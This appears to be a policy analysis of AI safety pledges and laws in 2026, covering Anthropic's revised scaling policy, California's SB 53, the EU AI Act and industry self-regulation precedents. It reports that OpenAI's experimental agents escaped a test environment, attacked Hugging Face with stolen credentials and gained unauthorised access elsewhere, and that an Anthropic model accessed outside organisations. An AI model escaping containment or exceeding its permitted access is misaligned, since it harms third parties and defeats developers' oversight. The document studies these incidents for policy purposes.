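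Version 3.0 of Anthropic's pledge, released in February 2026, made weaker safeguards the default. Anthropic had previously started from strong safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals did not match them. It now promises to strengthen its safeguards if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For instance, protection against theft by the most capable state-backed hackers has become a recommendation for the whole industry.

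Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have such a model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither situation looks likely to arise soon, because several companies are close together at the frontier and know little about one another's safeguards.

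In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The reports also cover any internal model that could pose significantly more risk than the public ones. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors create risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a model is highly capable and its published report leaves out important information.

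### The reasons for the change

Anthropic gave several reasons besides competition. Its tests were much less decisive than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Anthropic therefore lacked the clear test results it had hoped to use to persuade governments and other companies to act.

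Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the later requirements alone. It cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that full protection against the best-equipped state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous pause. The result, in words Gallagher quotes, was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

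A law with the same threshold would create the same pressure if the company still did the testing. Independent testers would reduce that pressure while keeping the pause. Anthropic instead removed the penalty, which should make its reports more honest, but an alarming report no longer obliges it to pause.

Karnofsky is also more pessimistic about rivals than the official explanation, which describes a collective action problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity, so he does not accept the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He had been arguing for the rewrite since early 2025, well before the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

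### Critics and defenders

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the revision as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the pause. Gallagher recalls that two analysts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also points out that Anthropic had already written a separate and thinner document to comply with California's SB 53, so the detailed commitments in its main policy were never legally binding.

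The timing also helps the critics, because Anthropic dropped an obligation just as it was about to matter. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic had by then voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not avoided the subject.

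GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but later accepted it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

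They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since proposed letting the US government block dangerous releases, which addresses at least part of that complaint.

### Breach or learning

Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, so revising it did not break the letter of the policy. The company has not said that any model reached the point where the old version would have required a pause.

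The revision is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed. As ITPro quotes it, the promise not to develop or deploy a model with uncontrolled risks contains no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. The clause about evolving approaches may permit the revision. If it does, any signatory can use it to withdraw the most important promise in the text without breaking the commitments.

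The withdrawal of a promise can be judged by what the company learned after making it. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its tests would be, so it was reasonable to change a policy that relied on clear results. It had much less to learn about competition, because the 2023 version already had an exception for reckless rivals, and Anthropic therefore knew from the start that others might not stop. The rewrite was partly a correction and partly a retreat from a competitive disadvantage that the company had foreseen.

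Not all later revisions loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers, which suggests that the company was not only trying to escape its commitments. By July Anthropic had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in less than five months.

Anthropic is also more likely to keep its new promises, because it chose roadmap goals that it thought it could reach. In April it announced that it had met two of them by starting ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both may be worthwhile, but neither required Anthropic to give up a product or fall behind a rival, so they are weak evidence of whether it would keep a safeguard that did.

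## Are binding AI rules enforced?

Binding AI rules have a shorter record than pledges. California has been able to fine frontier developers since January 2026 and the European Commission since August 2026, but neither had publicly fined one by early December. Both have opened investigations, though, and California has taken OpenAI to court under older laws. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of the binding rules, and it fell outside the incident-reporting rules of California's SB 53.

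### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The law does not set the danger thresholds or require a developer to hire outside evaluators, but the developer must disclose the extent to which it used them.

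A large developer publishes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public cannot request those summaries or the reports of safety incidents. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual overview of the incidents.

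A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in a particular way, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing some whistleblowers for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

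The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this restriction to late amendments. An engineer with other duties who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

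Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and have a maximum of $1 million. Legislators had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but risks no fine under that clause.

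SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This supports part of the pessimistic view of safeguards, because an agency and its supplier could agree on terms that override a state safety duty. The state legislature accepted this weakness when it passed the law.

### The first accusation under SB 53

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken it. It claimed that OpenAI had violated both the law and its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Before 2026, an argument over a framework's wording would not have reached court, but SB 53 lets the attorney general ask a court to settle it.

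OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty had become public by early December.

The office may have investigated and agreed with OpenAI, may still be investigating, or may never have started. Confidentiality protects companies from damaging rumours, but it leaves other developers without guidance on how closely they must follow their frameworks.

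OpenAI has argued that its framework was ambiguous. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. A sincere misreading might therefore excuse OpenAI's public statements but not the release.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet, but they escaped. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint (summarised in Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging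 Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

SB 53 requires developers to report four types of critical safety incident. The table compares each type with what is publicly known about the attack.

| Incident that a developer must report | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and death or injury results | No; nobody reported a death or injury |
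| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No; nobody reported harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Partly; OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported a death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguably |

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The rule on deception comes closest to applying. It has an exception for tests, but that might not apply because OpenAI designed its tests to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive the company. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception, rather than exploiting a technical weakness, and that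 catastrophe had become materially more likely.

This gap was partly deliberate. The Assembly's analysis lists an amendment that limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. That spares companies from reporting every minor malfunction, but officials may not hear about a near miss. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and settle for a narrower one.

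OpenAI also wants the gap closed, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not one in which agents broke into only their own developer's systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against that kind of attack.

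The omission matters because SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning: companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while officials check their claims. The report urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In July, the public learned about one of the most informative incidents so far because OpenAI chose to announce it.

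### The EU's powers and first requests

The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting rule, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident does not always have to involve death or injury to qualify. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents might not have to be reported.

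The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and keep the models secure. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models. The act also covers more types of harm than California's law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

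These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

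The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, the lawyer for model providers who wrote it, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the office can send another request, and then a fine may follow.

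In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, spoke publicly about the AI Office's information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links them to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had read both companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient. Outside researchers often judge a company's disclosures insufficient too, but they cannot require it to provide more.

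The office may still have trouble using its powers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that size could examine a handful of developers, but it would have to compete with them for experts. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it choose what to investigate.

The act's reach is also unclear. Lawyers disagree about whether it applies to the summer's incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and this exemption might cover OpenAI's agents, which ran on experimental models. If courts read the exemption broadly, the act could miss dangers that arise before release, much as SB 53's reporting rules did.

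The reporting duty has had mixed results so far. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the act, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems". The Commission knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. The act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may or may not have broken the law by not filing.

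Four months is too soon to expect a large fine, since the Commission has to gather evidence that would survive an appeal. It has shown that it will use its investigative powers, but not yet that it would order a leading developer to change or withdraw a valuable model.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California's model closely. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms in all three laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the general approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

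New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but contains no whistleblower protections of its own. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

Illinois's law differs mainly in keeping its audit requirement. KPMG (2026) dates the law to mid-2026. The source for its reporting deadlines is Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, which described the bill before it became law.

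| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Independent audit | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional | For staff who work on critical risks |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Optional | None of its own |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger may be imminent | Required | Yes |
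| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets deadlines by severity | Not required by the act itself, but the Commission can evaluate models | Yes, with a reporting channel at the AI Office |

OpenAI has endorsed basing a national standard on the states' approach, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". A company that must comply in California gains little from weaker rules elsewhere and may prefer one familiar set of duties. Illinois's requirement for outside audits will test OpenAI's support, because the other two states let companies decide whether to involve outsiders.

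### What the maximum fines would cost

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. The table uses a round $20 billion and the fine for a single violation. Revenue has probably grown since then, so the fixed fines would now be an even smaller share of it.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
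|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| Earlier maximum considered for SB 53 | $10 million | 0.05% | Just over 4 hours |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

California's maximum fine looks more serious for a developer that has only just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, but it is still less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine deters a company only if the chance of paying it is high enough, so even the EU's maximum could be too low for a company that expects to escape detection or to gain a great deal from an early release.

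A hundred violations would raise California's maximum penalty to $100 million, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a developer runs the same inadequate test for three months, a court might count one failure to follow the developer's framework, or one for each model, week or test.

A company facing a case also has to pay lawyers, take up executives' time and deal with bad publicity, and the case can produce documents that injured people might later use in their own lawsuits. A company preparing to sell shares therefore has more to lose than the fine alone. But the threat of having to change or withdraw a model probably deters a well-funded company more.

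### California's case against OpenAI

California has asked a court for that kind of order under laws much older than SB 53. Its suit, filed on 16 November 2026, names both OpenAI's foundation and its business. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community or many people share.

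The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI misled the public, broke its own policies, and deliberately omits or removes protections from models while training and experimenting with them. There can be good reasons to do this, since a test of a model's full hacking ability would reveal little if the model refused to hack. But it makes containing the test much more important.

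The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. The state presents this as evidence of serious gaps in monitoring.

The state alleges that, besides Hugging Face, agents gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. They also allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

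If those figures count the same kind of incident, an investigator with legal powers learned of about three times as many as the public did. OpenAI may have had a reason to leave some out, such as that they were repeated or trivial escapes. California says it cannot judge this because OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

The attorney general's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later, about four months after the attack, which is quick for a complicated case. The office claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications.

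OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and to stronger safeguards it had introduced since the attack. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so.

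Other developers' models have also broken out of tests, which supports part of this answer and may persuade a court that preventing escapes is difficult. It helps less against the claim of deception, because a company that finds a problem hard to solve can still avoid telling the public it has solved it. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI's statements were misleading.

California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants any profits from those practices and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000. If it counted each of 400,000 misled users as a violation, each defendant would owe up to $1 billion. The fine per violation is smaller than under SB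 53, but the total could be much larger.

The older laws have other advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines, and its ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices generally, so the attorney general does not have to show that an escaped agent might have killed 50 people.

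### Could enforcement make companies promise less?

As the Cruise lawsuit showed, deception law applies more easily to precise assurances than to vague ones. A company that promises to monitor every test run faces legal risk if records show that some runs were not monitored. A court would probably treat a statement that the company "takes safety seriously" as puffery.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. In another invented example, a precise promise earns a company goodwill worth 3, but there is a 10% chance that the company will break it and have to pay 40. The expected cost is 4, so the promise is worth −1. A vague promise that earns only 2, with a 10% chance of costing 5, is worth 1.5, so the company does better making the vague promise.

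But the company could keep its precise promise and monitor its compliance better. If that cut the chance of a breach to 2%, the expected cost of a breach would fall to 0.8 and the promise would be worth 2.2 before the cost of monitoring. The company would then prefer the precise promise as long as the monitoring cost less than 0.7. Enforcement therefore improves behaviour where monitoring costs little and the public rewards precise promises. Elsewhere, it encourages companies to make vague ones.

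SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish something on each of its ten subjects. But Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's minimum to Fortune as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", and a developer that fears a lawsuit can still write a shorter plan or weaken the one it has.

OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the summer's incidents, according to Constantin's report on SB 53. The new text will offer some evidence of how companies respond to legal risk. More precise commitments on monitoring would suggest that the prospect of enforcement need not lead companies to promise less. Vaguer commitments would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI might have chosen them to reduce its legal risk or because it learned that some of its old tests did not work.

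A duty that does not depend on a promise avoids this incentive. The EU requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks whatever they have told the public. California's nuisance claim is similar, because a company can endanger the public without saying anything misleading. If only the deception claim succeeds, other developers will have a strong reason to edit the statements on their websites. A successful nuisance claim would also give them a reason to improve their test environments.

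### What happened to New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must get an independent bias audit of the tools, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law has been in force long enough for researchers to measure compliance.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

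Employers that had not published an audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Neither the researchers nor job applicants could tell which.

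A December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller suggests that the city was missing many violations. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those might turn out to be lawful, but the difference is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain.

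The department had relied mainly on complaints, which works when victims know that something has gone wrong. A rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision. People outside an AI company know even less about its internal tests, and even OpenAI says it learned of its agents' escape when the company they attacked told it.

Frontier AI should be easier to supervise in one respect, since a regulator has to watch a few well-known developers instead of thousands of employers. Legislators can also define more clearly who is covered, because revenue and computing power are easier to measure than how much a manager relies on software. A regulator may still need the company's records to check those figures.

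A December 2026 California proposal calls for independent audits of AI developers, a requirement that legislators removed from SB 53 before passing it. Auditors could examine internal tests that the public never sees and report a breach before anyone is hurt. But New York City's law also requires independent audits, and most employers in the study had published none. California would need officials to decide which developers need an audit, read the results and act when an audit is missing.

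## Do pledges lead to law or hold it off?

The companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to hire outside auditors. This could make it easier for California to require audits by law, because legislators could see how audits work in practice. The promise could also make such a law harder to pass, because opponents could argue that the problem is already solved.

As Wildeford argues, legislators can copy the voluntary practices that work and add duties that nobody volunteered for.

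Pledges may instead hold off a law, if companies promise just enough to make it seem unnecessary. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill gives an example from electricity generation. Power companies that opposed regulation of toxic coal ash relied on a voluntary plan instead, and the US Environmental Protection Agency backed away from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. But political opposition had already stalled the regulations, so the plan may have been an excuse for inaction rather than its cause.

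### How forestalling works

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998 working paper; published in a journal in 2000) models how polluting companies can forestall regulation. The companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to accept these cuts or campaign for more. If people campaign, they pay the cost of organising, both sides lobby, and the government may require further cuts. Finally, the companies make and sell their products under whatever limits apply.

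The public and the companies each compare a pledge with the likely result of a political fight over regulation. The public accepts the pledge if fighting would leave it no better off. The companies offer the pledge if it costs them less than lobbying and complying with the law would. Both can prefer the pledge because it spares them the expense of the fight.

In a hypothetical example, the public gains 1 and the companies lose 1 for each unit of safeguards. Without a pledge, a fight over legislation leads to a law requiring 6 units. The public loses 2 and the companies lose 1 in the fight itself, so overall the public gains 4 and the companies lose 7.

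Suppose each unit the companies pledge raises the level of safeguards after a fight by 0.2. If they pledge 5 units, a fight would raise the total to 7, which is worth 5 to the public after subtracting the cost of fighting. The public gets the same 5 by accepting the pledge, so it has no reason to fight. It ends up with weaker safeguards than the law would have provided, but it is still better off by 1 than it would be without a pledge. The table shows how the result changes with the cost of fighting.

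| Cost of a fight to the public | Smallest pledge the public accepts | What the companies do | Public's gain | Public's gain if nobody could pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.25 | Fight | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 6.25 | Pledge 6.25 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | Pledge 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | Pledge 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Companies pledge less when the public finds it harder to organise, but the public can also lose if organising becomes too easy. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, when the cost of organising is 0.2, companies would have to pledge so much that they would rather fight, and the public gains less than it would at a cost of 1. The paper therefore warns against assuming that governments should always subsidise consumer groups' lobbying. It also favours letting companies agree on pledges together, because each would otherwise prefer to leave the sacrifice to its rivals.

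The public gains from forestalling only under certain conditions, one of which is that the pledge doesn't weaken the public's position in a later fight. Suppose legislators take the pledge to mean the problem is solved, so that each unit pledged lowers the public's gain from a fight by 0.2 instead of raising it. The public would then accept a pledge of only 3.33, which is less than the 4 it could have gained by fighting before anyone pledged.

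In the model, companies also cannot take back their pledges, for example because they have built cleaner factories. AI companies can usually revise theirs. A pledge of 5 that has an even chance of being dropped is worth 2.5 on average. If the public expected the pledge to be kept, it would give up a fight worth 4.

There is some evidence that the threat of regulation makes companies act. American factories cut their emissions of seventeen toxic chemicals by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited those emissions. Maxwell and colleagues found that emissions per dollar of goods were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after allowing for the possibility that pollution affected membership. This supports the claim that companies do more when they expect pressure, but it does not show that their efforts prevented any laws.

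### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

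King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies in the programme were dirtier than others at the start and then improved more slowly. When the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They found no sign that the programme sped up its members' improvement, though it may not have slowed it either.

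*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership in a self-regulation program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

The same researchers found that the programme did much better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 a year, which would still save $180 million annually. A plausible reason the programme did better on accidents than on pollution is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the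 harm from pollution falls on other people. If the same is true of AI, pledges will work best against failures that hurt the developer.

The programme required independent certification from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Results from before then are therefore a better guide to what happens when companies check their own compliance than to self-regulation in general.

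Regulators can also affect whether companies keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their results suggest that regular inspections do more to make pledges work than threatening to punish companies that refuse to pledge.

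### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the National Commission's 2011 report, INPO sent a team of about 20 people, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each site every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, and each plant received a grade from 1 to 5.

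Once a year, INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s. The grades also affected insurance premiums and cover, according to slides published by CSIS.

INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems at particular plants, and the commission could order a shutdown. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the commission did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

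However, the arrangement left the public less informed about the industry. On about twelve occasions in two years, the commission decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, but INPO's reports were confidential.

INPO has a strong reputation. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the commission's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive" than his own agency's. Stricter regulation followed the same accident, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's good record is due to INPO.

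INPO's success may now be weakening the government's oversight. The commission is planning fewer inspections at power plants, and Nieh has defended such plans by pointing to the industry's safety culture. But only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, Nuclear News reported. If the regulator inspects less because established companies police themselves well, newcomers could escape scrutiny from both the regulator and INPO.

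### Does AI have the same conditions?

The table compares frontier AI with both industries.

| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 180 in the trade association | 26 utilities | Six signed the accord |
| Competition | Strong | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| Outside checks | None required by the programme | Regular inspections by INPO and the regulator | Mostly voluntary, or by auditors the company chooses |
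| Threat behind the promise | Expulsion, which the association never used | The regulator could close a plant | Real in the EU, weaker in US states and weakest in Washington |

So few companies develop frontier AI that they could monitor one another. They also share a reputation, since an accident at one could lead the public to demand limits on all of them. A similar concern helped persuade nuclear companies to support the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

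Nuclear utilities could let one another's staff into their plants without losing many customers, but AI companies would be showing their most valuable secrets to direct competitors. An independent inspector could reduce that problem, but only if all the companies accepted the same one. Even INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety organization, faced challenges from some members in its first five years, despite a regulator's backing. The industry then gave it more authority.

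AI also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States. The closest substitute is the EU's power to keep a model out of its market.

### AI pledges that became law

SB 53 is the clearest example of AI pledges leading to law. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the bill would "codify" voluntary commitments, including those leading developers made in Seoul. By then companies had written frameworks, tested models and published results, so legislators could require these practices without inventing them.

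The pledges may also have limited what SB 53 required. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom appointed a group of experts whose "trust, but verify" approach shaped SB 53. Unlike SB 1047, it required little beyond what companies were already doing. Pledges can therefore help a modest law pass while making a stronger one look excessive. It is hard to tell whether that happened here, because SB 1047 failed before the companies published most of the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

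The EU's AI Act was already in force when experts finished the voluntary code of practice in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most powerful models to have a safety framework, much like those some companies had already written voluntarily.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

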